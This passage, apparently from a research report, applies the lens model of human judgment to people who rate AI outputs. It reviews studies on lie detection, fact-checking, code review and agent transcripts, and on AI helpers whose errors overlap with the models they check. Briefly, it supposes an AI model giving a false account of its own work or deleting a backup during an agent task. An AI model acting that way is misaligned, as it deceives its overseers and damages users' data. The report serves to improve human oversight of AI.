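Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, identify the first condition with $R_e$ and illustrate it with a fair coin, which nobody can learn to predict. The match is inexact because $R_e$ covers only weighted sums of the cues an analyst has recorded, whereas a valid cue can be anything the judge can perceive. For example, the nurses' infection signs would have shown up in the residual correlation ($C$) until someone listed them. The second condition, the chance to learn, mainly affects $G$, though people can also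 learn patterns that belong to $C$.

Larrick and Feiler also point out that an expert can face both a predictable and an unpredictable question about the same object. A financial analyst can value a company's stock from its earnings but can hardly ever predict how the price will change. Kaufmann and colleagues' studies include a similar contrast. Judgments by 43 bank loan officers about which companies had gone bankrupt correlated at 0.51 with the actual outcomes, while predictions of returns by 38 professional security analysts correlated at only 0.12.

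Raters' confidence is a poor guide to which tasks meet these conditions. Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence often reflects how consistent the evidence is rather than how good it is, so people become overconfident when the evidence is both redundant and weak. A chatbot answer could easily have this effect if its tone, headings and citations all suggest care.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

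The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished between kind and wicked environments for learning. Feedback in a kind environment is plentiful, accurate and connected to the judgment it bears on, while feedback in a wicked one is poor, misleading or missing. Hogarth's best-known example is a physician in early 20th-century New York who believed he could diagnose typhoid from the look of the tongue. He was invariably right because he felt each patient's tongue with his hands before making the prediction, and so spread the disease himself.

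Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, turn this into a comparison between two sets of cases, those from which a person learns and those to which the person applies the lesson. The environment is kind if the two sets match, apart from random error. Their running example is a manager who learns from past applicants how well a test predicts job performance, and it can go wrong in four ways:

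- The manager sees only part of the range, because low scorers never got the job.
- The applicants have changed, and the high scorers no longer apply.
- The manager's own actions altered the results, for example because the people who were hired received special mentoring.
- The manager relied on something unrelated to performance, such as physical appearance.

Random error limits $R_e$, but a larger sample helps a person learn the underlying pattern despite it. Systematic mismatch lowers $G$, because the person learns weights that fit the cases they learned from but not the ones they now judge, and more experience of the same kind may not help. Suppose a rater learns to judge answers from an older model whose false answers are also clumsily written. When a newer model writes everything smoothly, the rater keeps treating smooth writing as a sign of truth.

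### Hammond's cognitive continuum

Kenneth Hammond, who brought the lens model into the study of experts, focused more on how people think about a task. His cognitive continuum theory places intuition at one end of a scale and analysis at the other, with most real judgment somewhere between. Tasks also fall along this scale. People tend to use intuition when a task has many overlapping cues, all visible at once, and no agreed formula, and analysis when it has a few measurable cues and an explicit rule. The theory predicts that people judge best when their way of thinking suits the task. Shanteau considered his own theory similar, though with several new components.

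This theory is most relevant to $R_s$, since someone who follows an explicit rule can repeat the procedure exactly. But a rule that leaves out useful cues can lower $G$ and $C$ at the same time. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment by Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman in which physicians diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, a written list of the features visible in it, or the list followed by the photograph. Residents were more accurate if they read the list first. Family practitioners and dermatologists did worse with the list, even though every feature on it was present in the photograph. They apparently had a visual routine that picked out the relevant features, and the list disrupted it.

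A checklist on a rating form may help new raters notice what matters but get in the way of specialists, so AI developers should try it on both groups before requiring it.

### How the theories fare against the data

Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis tests several of these ideas. One is that people learn valid cues when there are some to learn, so $G$ should be higher in more predictable environments. In field studies, $R_e$ correlated at 0.52 with $R_s$ but at 0.22 with $G$, and the latter was not statistically significant. In laboratory studies, $R_e$ correlated with neither. Professionals in predictable environments therefore seem to judge more consistently, but there is little evidence that they weight the cues better.

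One possible reason for the difference is that a professional may have had years to form stable habits, while a laboratory participant typically makes a few dozen judgments. The difference could also be a statistical artifact. Every field environment had more than three cues, and regressions with many cues and few items overstate both $R_e$ and $R_s$. If some studies overfit more than others, the two would be correlated across studies even if judges did not respond to predictability at all.

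On expertise, the raw averages are unflattering:

| | Environments | $r_a$ | $G$ | $R_s$ | $R_e$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 200 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Some training | 29 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Experts | 27 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.17 |

The experts also had harder tasks, with less predictable criteria. When Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for $R_e$ and $C$, experts were more consistent than novices but no better at matching and no more accurate. Controlling for $C$ may understate the experts' advantage, because Karelaia and Hogarth treat $C$ partly as a property of the task, but it would also reflect an expert's special knowledge.

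Kaufmann and colleagues' meta-analysis, which overlaps with this one, shows the same pattern. Before correction for measurement error, experts averaged 0.83 on $R_s$ and students 0.71, but experts' achievement averaged 0.37 and students' 0.40. The two groups mostly did different tasks, so these averages cannot show what would happen if a developer replaced students with experts on the same task.

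The worst result in that meta-analysis may not be evidence against the idea that valid cues and professional experience produce skill, because the cues may have been less valid than they seemed. In four psychological tasks, experts had an $R_e$ of 0.80 and an $R_s$ of 0.85 but a $G$ of only 0.17, which seems to show that they consistently misused good cues. But most of these experts were predicting violence by inmates or psychiatric patients, in studies with 17 to 19 cues and only 33 to 40 cases. If the regressions used all the cues, even a completely random outcome would produce an $R_e$ of about 0.7. The low $G$ may therefore mean that the experts failed to match a pattern that was largely noise. Kahneman and Klein would expect their lack of skill whether or not the cues were valid, since staff seldom get clear feedback on such predictions.

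The number of cues has a clearer effect. Achievement fell from 0.63 in two-cue tasks to 0.51 in tasks with more than three cues. Matching also fell, as described earlier, while consistency stayed the same. In these more complex tasks, judges who had to find the cue values themselves weighted the cues better ($G$ of 0.80 versus 0.67) but less consistently ($R_s$ of 0.75 versus 0.83) than judges who received the values from the experimenter. Hammond's theory would predict this kind of trade-off, though the two groups of studies differed in other ways too.

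Tasks were also harder when one cue outweighed all the others combined. Achievement averaged 0.51 in these tasks, compared with 0.66 in tasks where all cues counted equally. Matching and consistency were also lowest when one cue dominated. Many safety ratings have this structure, because a single dangerous instruction should outweigh any number of polite and accurate paragraphs.

The findings on feedback fit the theories least well. Karelaia and Hogarth compared judges' first and last blocks of trials, which were on average about 100 trials apart. They distinguished outcome feedback, which gives the right answer after each judgment, from cognitive feedback, which describes the judge's own weights, and task information, which describes how the cues relate to the criterion. Neither outcome nor cognitive feedback improved performance after controlling for the judges' initial performance. Task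 information improved $G \times R_s$, the part of accuracy that depends on the judge, but had no significant effect on the gain in achievement.

Outcome feedback probably fails because the outcomes are noisy. In an uncertain task, a judge who weights the cues well will still often be wrong on a single case, and may respond by abandoning those weights. Earlier research cited by Karelaia and Hogarth found that outcome feedback helped in simple two-cue tasks but not in complex, uncertain ones. This is compatible with Kahneman and Klein's second condition, which requires unequivocal feedback over a long period, but it means that telling raters the right answer a hundred times may achieve little. A developer could instead tell raters how often a given model's confident answers turn out to be false.

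Larrick and Feiler's account of collective learning supports the same conclusion. Medical students do not have to discover every treatment by trial and error, because they first learn what thousands of earlier studies found. Raters who never see outcomes could likewise learn from someone else's audit.

### What the feature lists can and cannot explain

Shanteau's table sorts 21 professions by ten features that tend to occur together, so it cannot show which of them affect competence. Jobs with predictable problems, for example, usually offer better feedback too. Some features may even result from competence, since a field can develop decision aids and objective analysis only once it understands its subject.

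The researchers also judged expertise by different standards. Kahneman and Klein explain that those who study successful experts usually rely on the judgment of peers, while sceptics compare experts with the best available statistical model, which is a much more demanding test. This difference could explain part of the gap between the two lists of professions.

Comparisons within a profession are more convincing because the experts' training and talent stay the same. Forecasters predict temperature better than rain, for example, so the task must explain the difference. Shanteau and Dalgleish (2010), in *Expertise of Court Judges*, therefore argue for assessing experts on the specific tasks in their field rather than by general characteristics. Experiments can go further by changing the task directly. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics* compares experts and novices on a moderately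 ill-structured problem and then varies its structure. On the original problem, experts selected fewer but more diagnostic pieces of information and made more accurate judgments. The paper argues that their advantage should be greatest at this middle level, since very well-structured problems are easy for everyone and very ill-structured ones are too hard even for experts.

Task features that occur together can still help a developer predict which tasks raters will judge badly. They are a weaker guide to what to change, because improving feedback will do little if the main obstacle is uninformative cues.

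### Predictions for eight rating tasks

The table below applies these features to AI ratings. Its predictions are inferences from the theories, not the theorists' own findings. They assume that the rater sees the prompt, the response, and any aid mentioned in the row.

| Rating task | What helps the rater | What hinders the rater | Predicted weak term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style and format | Static text, visible cues, written guidelines | Personal taste may differ from the guidelines | $G$ |
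| A checkable factual claim | Static, concerns things, objective answer exists | The text alone may not reveal the truth | $R_e$, unless the rater has a source |
| Code with tests | Rapid feedback, a decision aid, separable parts | Tests miss some faults | $R_e$, for faults outside the tests |
| Breach of a written rule | Repetitive, comes apart into clauses | Borderline cases, one clause can decide the label | $R_s$ |
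| A reply to a person in crisis | Professional guidance exists | Concerns behaviour, outcome depends on facts outside the text, no feedback | $R_e$, then $G$ |
| Honesty of a model's account of itself | Some claims can be compared with its actions | The process that produced the answer is hidden | $R_e$ |
| Promise of a research proposal | Experts can check the method | Unique, long delay, success depends on unknown facts | $R_e$ |
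| Safety of a long agent transcript | The full record of actions may be available | Very many cues, one step can outweigh the rest | $G$, then $R_s$ |

Code with tests has the features most favourable to reliable judgment, and a model's account of itself has some of the least favourable. If an account describes checking each step to reach an answer, the rater can judge whether it is clear and plausible, but a false account can also be clear and plausible. Better instructions or more careful raters cannot help if true and false accounts look the same.

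An agent transcript records what a model did while carrying out a task on its own. The evidence may be in plain view, such as one command that deletes a backup, so $R_e$ could be high. But it is hard for raters to notice that command among hundreds of harmless ones and give it enough weight. It could help to divide the question into parts, such as whether the model deleted anything it had not created.

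Expertise is likely to be fractionated within several rows, with raters judging some parts of a task well and others poorly. A mental health professional may reliably recognise a reply that breaks accepted guidance for someone in crisis, but be unable to tell which of two acceptable replies would do more good. A scientist may be good at judging whether a proposal's method is sound but poor at judging whether the idea will work. Developers who ask raters only which response is better combine the two questions and cannot tell which one the rater answered.

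### What raters learn from matching one another

Raters of AI outputs usually learn whether they agreed with other raters, but seldom whether they were right. This feedback is appropriate when the criterion is what most people think, but on factual questions raters learn from it to predict each other's answers rather than the correct one.

Suppose an answer's accuracy depends on its tone and its dates, with standardised weights of 0.3 and 0.6 as in the earlier example, and the two cues are uncorrelated. A careful rater weights both cues correctly, and the other raters use tone alone. The careful rater's matching is 1 with the truth and 0.45 with the other raters. Each disagreement with the group counts as a mistake, so the careful rater learns to ignore the dates. The rater's matching with the group then rises to 1, and matching with the truth falls to 0.45. If $R_s$ is 0.8 throughout and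 $C$ is zero, achievement drops from 0.54 to 0.24 while the rater's agreement score improves.

Like the typhoid doctor, the raters help produce the outcomes that seem to prove them right. Each rater who moves towards the group strengthens the consensus and makes the next dissenter look more mistaken. The effect is worse if the developer also drops raters for low agreement, since those most likely to be dropped include any who were checking the dates.

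Gold items, whose correct answers the developer already knows, can break this cycle because developers can use them to reward raters for being right. But developers can write them only for questions that someone has already settled. A rater who learns from these items may be practising on the easiest part of the job, much like the manager in Hogarth and colleagues' example, who saw results only for the applicants who were hired.

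## How well visible features predict the truth

Rewarding raters for correct answers can help only if the responses contain signs of what is correct. Environmental predictability, $R_e$, measures how well those signs predict the correct answer. A developer who blames careless rating when the signs are weak will spend money on training and quality checks that cannot solve the problem.

### The limit on cue-based judgment

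When the residual correlation $C$ is zero, the lens model equation reduces to $r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s$. Training can improve $G$ and care can improve $R_s$, but neither value can exceed 1, so achievement cannot exceed $R_e$. If $R_e$ is 0.36, for example, even a perfectly consistent rater with ideal weights would choose the better of two random answers only about 62% of the time.

A rater can pass this limit only by using something that the analyst's linear model omits, which would show up as a positive $C$. A firmer limit counts everything available to the rater, including what the rater already knows, and every way of combining it. Let $m$ be the best possible prediction of the criterion from all this material, and let $R_{\max}$ be the correlation between $m$ and the criterion. For any judgment that the rater forms from the same material,

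$$r_a = R_{\max} \times \mathrm{corr}(m, \text{judgment})$$

This equation has no $C$ term because whatever $m$ does not predict is unrelated to anything available to the rater, and therefore to the judgment.

The limit therefore depends on the rater as well as the text. The misdated battle in the earlier example would stand out to a historian but not to most other people. A developer can raise the limit by hiring historians or by giving raters a search engine.

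### How to estimate it

The analyst takes a random sample of the items that raters label and establishes the criterion for each one by a method the raters lack, such as fact-checking with plenty of time, running a full set of software tests, or checking later what happened. The analyst then records only what appears on the rater's screen. The name of the model that wrote an answer may predict its accuracy well, but the analyst leaves it out if raters cannot see it.

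Next, the analyst fits a statistical model to some of the items and uses it to predict the criterion for the rest. The correlation between these predictions and the criterion is the estimate of predictability. All responses to the same prompt should go on the same side of the split; otherwise the model can learn how accurate answers to that prompt tend to be. For preference labels, the model should predict which of the two responses is better, since that is what the rater has to judge.

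Testing on new items guards against overfitting, which inflates $R_e$ just as it inflates $R_s$. Suppose 10 cues appear to explain 40% of the variance in the accuracy of 40 answers, which gives an $R_e$ of 0.63. The standard adjustment for $k$ cues and $n$ items is

$$R^2_{\text{adj}} = 1-(1-R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-k-1}$$

The adjustment reduces the 40% to 19%, and $R_e$ to 0.44. It does not help if the analyst picked those 10 cues from a longer list because they fitted best. Even a test on new answers needs a fair number of them. With 200, an estimate of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.39 to 0.60.

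The estimate is a lower bound on $R_{\max}$, since a better model might find a pattern that this one missed. Raters provide another lower bound, because if any of them reaches an achievement of 0.6 from the screen alone, the limit for that rater is at least 0.6. A language model is often the strongest predictor, but it may draw on knowledge that the raters lack. Comparing it with a simple model of length, tone and formatting gives a rough idea of how much of its accuracy depends on knowledge.

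### Why people fail to catch liars

Lie detection is the best-studied example of a task with weak cues. In the usual experiment, people watch videos of speakers and judge whether each one is lying or telling the truth. Across 206 studies, they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers had two explanations, that people look for the wrong signs or that liars give few signs. In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) used the lens model in four meta-analyses to decide between them.

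They first examined which cues lead people to judge someone a liar, using results on 66 cues from 153 separate samples, with 4,638 speakers and 18,837 judges. In surveys, people usually say that liars look away, but eye contact was only weakly related to people's actual judgments. Speakers were much more likely to seem deceptive if they came across as incompetent or ambivalent, or if their story was implausible. The judges' own accounts of how they made their ratings were therefore unreliable.

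The second meta-analysis compared 57 of these cues with signs of actual deception, using data from an earlier review. These are some of the correlations, where a positive number means that more of the cue goes with deception:

| Cue | With being judged deceptive | With being deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Seems competent | −0.59 | −0.02 |
| Seems ambivalent | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Plausible story | −0.47 | −0.11 |
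| Amount of detail | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| Looks away | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Eye contact | −0.15 | 0.00 |

Across all 57 cues, the two columns correlated at 0.59. People mostly use cues in the right direction but rely on them far too heavily. The average size of the correlations was 0.25 with judgments and 0.09 with deception. This excess does not lower matching, because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves $G$ unchanged. When Hartwig and Bond scaled down the judges' correlations by a common factor, only one of the 57 cues still differed significantly between the columns. Apparent competence looks like an exception in the table, but only three samples, with 90 speakers in total, had tested whether it predicts lying.

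Because these two sets of correlations came from different studies, the third meta-analysis used only the 25 samples in which researchers had measured both. The correlation between the two sets was higher in these samples, averaging 0.72 and ranging from −0.68 to 0.97. Judges were more accurate in the samples where it was higher.

The last meta-analysis combined the cues. It included only regressions whose authors had chosen the cues in advance and adjusted for their number. Cues predicted deception with an average $R_e$ of 0.36 and predicted people's judgments with an average $R_s$ of 0.63. Achievement in this field is typically 0.21, so if $C$ is zero,

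$$G = \frac{0.21}{0.36 \times 0.63} \approx 0.93$$

This is an inference because no study of lie detection had reported $C$. With values of $C$ typical of other judgment tasks, $G$ would be between 0.73 and 0.86.

People fail to catch liars mainly because the cues are weak, and this conclusion holds across the whole range of $G$ estimates. Perfect matching would raise achievement from 0.21 to 0.23, or to 0.27 on the least favourable estimate of $G$. An $R_e$ of 0.80, about average for other judgment tasks, would raise achievement to 0.47.

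Each figure comes from a different set of studies, so together they describe the field rather than a single experiment. They also seem to describe groups of judges. If half the statements are lies and one person judges 54% correctly, that person's yes-or-no verdicts have a correlation of only 0.08 with the truth. The 0.21 therefore probably comes from pooling many people's judgments of each speaker. A developer who collects one rating per item should expect a correlation of about 0.08 on a task this hard.

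Weak cues would explain why teaching people the real signs of lying has produced little or no improvement. In one experiment, training in made-up signs also helped slightly. Changing how the interviewer asks questions has worked better. In another experiment, everyone touched a briefcase, but only the liars stole a wallet from it. When the interviewer began by revealing that their fingerprints were on the briefcase, liars and truth-tellers both gave plausible explanations. When the interviewer asked about the briefcase without mentioning the fingerprints, liars often denied having been near it, which contradicted the fingerprint evidence.

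### From liars to language models

A rater who judges whether a model's text is honest faces a similar problem. Before writing guidance on the signs of a dishonest answer, a developer should use the same method to check whether those signs predict dishonesty. The briefcase experiment also suggests a way to create better cues. If the developer has a log of the model's actions during a task, a rater could ask the model what it did before showing it the log, and then compare its answer with the log.

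These numbers do not carry over to judging text from language models. Many of the 66 cues involve the voice, face or body, which text lacks. The verbal cues exist partly because people find it hard to invent a detailed and coherent story, and a language model may not have that difficulty. The match between the cues raters rely on and the cues that predict the truth could also be worse. Hartwig and Bond suggest that people's intuitions about liars are fairly good because everyday life gives them feedback on who lied. Raters have had far less of this feedback on language models, and what they learn from one model may not apply to the next, especially if training has made its errors harder to see.

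The criterion is also harder to establish. In a laboratory, the experimenter knows who is lying because they assigned the lies. When a model writes something false, it may be mistaken. A researcher needs further evidence to call the model dishonest, such as a log that contradicts its account or a correct answer from the same model to the same question in a neutral setting. A rater with only the text can judge whether it is plausible and, with some research, whether it is true, but not whether the model had information to the contrary.

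### Factual claims

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured how well people check facts in realistic AI text. They recruited 475 online workers, who judged 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models and could search the web. Individual ratings matched the reference label 75.1% of the time, and majority votes 80.6%. A rater who marked every sentence accurate would be right about all the true ones, so 50% is the wrong baseline for these figures.

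An AI system that searched the web correctly rated 87.7% of the same sentences, and a combination of AI and human ratings later reached 91.3%. Raters could therefore usually have found the evidence they needed. On these figures, individual raters could have avoided about two-thirds of their errors, so a lack of available evidence was not the main cause.

The raters' later improvement supports the same conclusion. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice, individual accuracy without AI help had risen to 82.7%. Practice does not change what is on the web, so the gain must have come from how people searched or judged. Some of the gain may reflect extra time, since raters completed about 13 ratings an hour in the last round, compared with 25 in the first.

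All the raters could search, so the study does not show how accurate they would be from the text alone. A rater who can't remember or look up the answer to a claim like the one about *The Wizard of Oz* has little besides style to judge it by.

### Code

A rater can see everything that matters in a short piece of code and still miss the fault. Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested 86 Python programmers in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. Participants saw a short function, a description of what it should do, and an assertion written by an AI model, which is a line of code that raises an error if the program's output does not meet a stated condition. They then judged whether the assertion was right.

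Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. With equal numbers of each, that is about 61% overall. The most extreme case was a function that lists the values two lists share. For this function, 92% accepted the correct assertion, but only 10% noticed that the incorrect one would raise an error on some correct outputs. Average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether people were right or wrong.

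$R_{\max}$ was close to 1, because a careful enough reader could have worked out every answer from the screen. But the errors were hard to see at a glance. Participants spent an average of 123 seconds on incorrect assertions they caught and 97 seconds on those they wrongly accepted. Neither programming experience nor Python skill predicted accuracy, so hiring more senior programmers would not have solved the problem.

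Longer code is probably harder to judge. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers reviewed proposed revisions and accepted more incorrect ones when the code was more complex. Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 practitioners, and 55.2% said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves was sufficient evidence to approve AI-written code, compared with 28.5% for code written by people. Kaufman and Murali's results suggest that such reasoning is less reliable than it feels.

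Running the code can expose a fault that a reader would miss. In an early experiment reported in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), some participants had a display that showed the program's values as it ran. All six failures to validate the AI's suggestions occurred among participants without the display, though the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. One of the participants who accepted a faulty suggestion never ran the code.

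*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports a similar benefit for AI reviewers. In one experiment, six AI reviewers assessed proposed software changes. When they received official test results, five of the six rejected fewer acceptable changes, and two judged every change correctly. In another experiment in the paper, telling two AI judges only that all the tests had passed made no significant difference.

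Some faulty code looks correct, and no reader can identify the fault without a specification to check the code against. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small tests in which an AI reviewer found all five textbook bugs every time. When the code instead broke an unwritten convention, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the reviewer and how obscure the convention was.

### Research ideas and slow-acting advice

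Whether a research idea will work depends on facts that nobody yet knows. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well experts predict the result. In an earlier study, experts had scored proposals for research on language models, some written by researchers and some by an AI system. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned 43 of these proposals to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. A panel of 58 experts reviewed the resulting papers without knowing who had proposed the idea. The scores before and after had little to do with each other:

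| Score | Correlation, 24 AI ideas | Correlation, 19 human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | −0.09 | 0.16 |

The samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.17 in the table runs from about −0.25 to 0.54, so the data do not rule out moderate foresight. The final scores are also opinions, and noise in either set of scores would pull the correlations towards zero.

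There is stronger evidence of a bias in favour of the AI's ideas. After researchers tried the ideas, the overall scores of the AI ideas fell by 1.98 points on a ten-point scale, while those of the human ideas fell by 0.63. The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas before the trial and lower afterwards, although the final difference was not statistically significant.

Reviewers' comments suggest that both $R_e$ and $G$ were low. Many of those who read only the proposal assumed that the method would work, and one admitted that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". They could not have learned the outcome by weighting the proposal's features differently. But reviewers of the finished papers also complained about missing comparisons and high computing costs, and a careful reader of the proposals might have foreseen some of these problems. To separate $R_e$ from $G$, an analyst would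 need a model trained on many completed projects to predict results from proposals. Si and colleagues recommend building such models, though their aim is to avoid having to carry out every idea.

Advice about a debt or a long illness presents the same difficulty, because its effects may take months to appear. They also depend on the person's circumstances and whether they follow the advice. The accuracy of ratings collected at the time, such as those from the clinicians in Elhassan and colleagues' study, cannot be determined from the ratings alone. A developer would have to save the ratings, contact the users later and compare the ratings with what happened.

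It might help to use average outcomes as the criterion instead of individual ones. Luck has a large effect on what happens to one person but averages out over many, so raters may be able to predict which kind of advice works better on average even if they cannot predict a single outcome. Where it is safe, a developer could measure the average effect by randomly assigning users different advice.

### Agent transcripts

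The record of an AI agent's work often contains the evidence a rater needs, but finding it takes a long time. *SearchAuditor* (2026) reports that failed runs by web-searching agents averaged 65,100 tokens (word fragments), which would take about three hours to read at an ordinary speed. The researchers had an AI model mark suspicious passages first, and human annotators then checked its suggestions.

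Most available figures measure agreement between annotators, which does not establish accuracy, but they show that difficulty depends on the question. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students read action histories and screenshots to judge whether an agent had fully completed its task. Pairs of annotators agreed on 89% to 99% of runs, depending on the agent.

Finding where a run went wrong is much harder. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), pairs of annotators chose the same step as the root cause only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. If each run has a single root cause, at most one annotator in a disagreeing pair can be right, so average accuracy was at most about 70% (40.3% plus half of the remaining 59.7%) and may have been much lower. Annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) agreed only moderately, even though they had to cite evidence for every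 error they marked.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) comes closer to testing accuracy because it compares labels with the agent's measured chance of success at each point in the run. One person with a software background labelled 40 runs. They avoided flagging successful runs, but most of the steps they blamed came after the chance of success had already fallen or where it did not change. One person's results are only suggestive, but the AI annotators had the same problem.

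All these studies concern failed tasks. A safety rater may have to find a harmful action in a run that succeeded, with no bad result as a sign that something went wrong. Raters may therefore be less accurate at finding harm than at finding failures.

### Giving the rater more evidence

A developer can raise the limit by giving raters information that their existing cues don't already provide. Suppose the existing cues predict the criterion with an $R_e$ of 0.50, and a new cue has the same validity on its own. If the new cue is uncorrelated with the old prediction, the combined $R_e$ is 0.71. If the two correlate at 0.9, it is only 0.51.

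Search results and test results can add a lot of information because they come from outside the response. Extra time adds no information by itself, but it lets raters use a source or work through the code. With a machine-checked proof, a computer verifies every step, so the rater doesn't have to judge the reasoning but must still decide whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Kaufman and Murali gave programmers a similar task, and the programmers missed half of the incorrect assertions.

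AI assistants can also find evidence that people would not look for. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of published papers and were impressed that the AI had read the code behind the results. One said that a human reviewer would not have opened it. A claim about a particular line of code is useful to a rater because the rater can check it.

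Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of AI help with no help, focusing on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident. The AI judged only about 60% of these correctly, while unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Raters who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time, the only statistically significant improvement. They did better than unaided raters where the AI's verdict was right, and no worse where it was wrong.

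When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they reached 86% accuracy on the sentences the AI had judged correctly but became less accurate than unaided raters on the ones it had got wrong, so there was no significant gain overall. Showing raters two opposing arguments, as in a debate, avoided this harm but did not help either.

The benefit disappeared as raters improved. In the last round, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters' judgments significantly worse. A developer who tests an assistant only once, on new raters, may therefore keep using it after it has started to make their judgments worse.

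Accuracy was highest when the AI rated the sentences it was confident about and a majority vote of people with access to its evidence decided the rest. This combination produced the 91.3% accuracy mentioned earlier, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when the people didn't have this help. Some of the two-point gain from the help may be due to practice, because many of the people who had it could have taken part before. In a later round, the combination reached 90.3% with experienced raters who had no help.

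Combining people with an AI does not always produce better results than the AI alone. In reviewing earlier work, Jain and colleagues report that OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques, outperformed individual people, but people who worked with it did no better than the model alone.

### When the helper shares the model's errors

An assistant can make raters more confident without telling them anything new. Kaufman and Murali showed some participants an AI-written explanation of each assertion. The explanations did not improve accuracy overall, even when they were correct. Explanations that left out one of the assertion's conditions raised average confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no explanation. Accuracy was lower with these explanations than with complete ones. A description of the code restates what the rater can already see, so at best it saves some effort.

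The problem is worse when the assistant makes the same mistakes as the model it is checking. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 answers are false, and an assistant approves 90% of the true ones. If it approves only 20% of the false answers, it passes 72 true answers and 4 false ones, so about 5% of the approved answers are false, compared with 20% of all answers. If it has learned the same falsehoods and approves 90% of the false answers, it passes 72 true and 18 false, and 20% of the approved answers are still false. The rater sees the same approval in both cases and has no way to tell that in the second it gives no information about whether an answer is true.

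Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured this overlap in pairs of AI models, without human raters. If two models wrongly accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and their errors correlate at $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, both will accept the same false claim 4% of the time if their errors are independent, and 12% of the time if their errors correlate at 0.5. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from a set of 15 and found that up to 37% of the claims both models accepted were false.

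Choosing an assistant from a different model family did little to reduce the share of false claims that both models accepted. With one method of reading the models' judgments from their internal activity, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the share rose slightly. This is because two models that are often wrong will sometimes be wrong together even if their errors are unrelated, as the first term of the formula shows. An accurate assistant from the same family may therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from a different family.

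The overlap may also grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their higher accuracy.

Gorbett and colleagues used an inexpensive check that shows models two claims that cannot both be true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, they share an error, which people can detect without knowing which claim is true. But the check misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

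Gold items can catch that case too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges gave inflated ratings to models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as correct whenever they would have given the same answers. The paper recommends calibrating every pairing of judge and model against known answers. When an AI judge assists human raters, this check should measure how often it approves false answers from the model under review. If it approves them about as often as true ones, raters should not see its verdict.

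## Whether raters give the same answer twice

Raters who have all the evidence they need can still judge the same response differently on different days. This inconsistency lowers their retest reliability, which limits how accurate they can be.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) follows the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff in treating retest reliability as a measure of stability. It distinguishes stability from reproducibility, which is agreement between people, and from accuracy, which is agreement with a standard. Low stability reduces both, but a rater can be perfectly stable without being accurate or agreeing with other raters, for example by always picking the longer answer.

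### How wavering limits accuracy

Suppose each score a rater gives is the sum of a stable judgment, which is the same every time, and a random lapse, which is not. Retest reliability, $r_{tt}$, is then the share of the variance in the scores that comes from the stable part. If the stable judgments correlate with the criterion at $r_{\text{stable}}$, the rater's achievement is

$$r_a = r_{\text{stable}}\sqrt{r_{tt}}$$

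Since $r_{\text{stable}}$ cannot exceed 1, achievement cannot exceed $\sqrt{r_{tt}}$. The nurses in Yang and colleagues' study made repeated judgments that correlated at 0.78, which limited their achievement to 0.88. Their actual achievement was 0.55, and it would have been only about 0.62 if their judgments had been perfectly consistent, so most of their error had some other cause.

A similar limit applies to choices between two responses. Suppose a rater has a stable choice for each pair but departs from it with probability $e$ on each occasion. The two answers match if the rater follows the stable choice both times or departs from it both times, so the rate of matching answers, $p$, is

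$$p=(1-e)^2+e^2 \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad e=\frac{1-\sqrt{2p-1}}{2}$$

A rater who gives the same answer twice 68% of the time has a lapse rate of 20%. This rater's labels will be right 80% of the time if their stable choices are always right, and 65% of the time if their stable choices are right 75% of the time.

### A retest after three days

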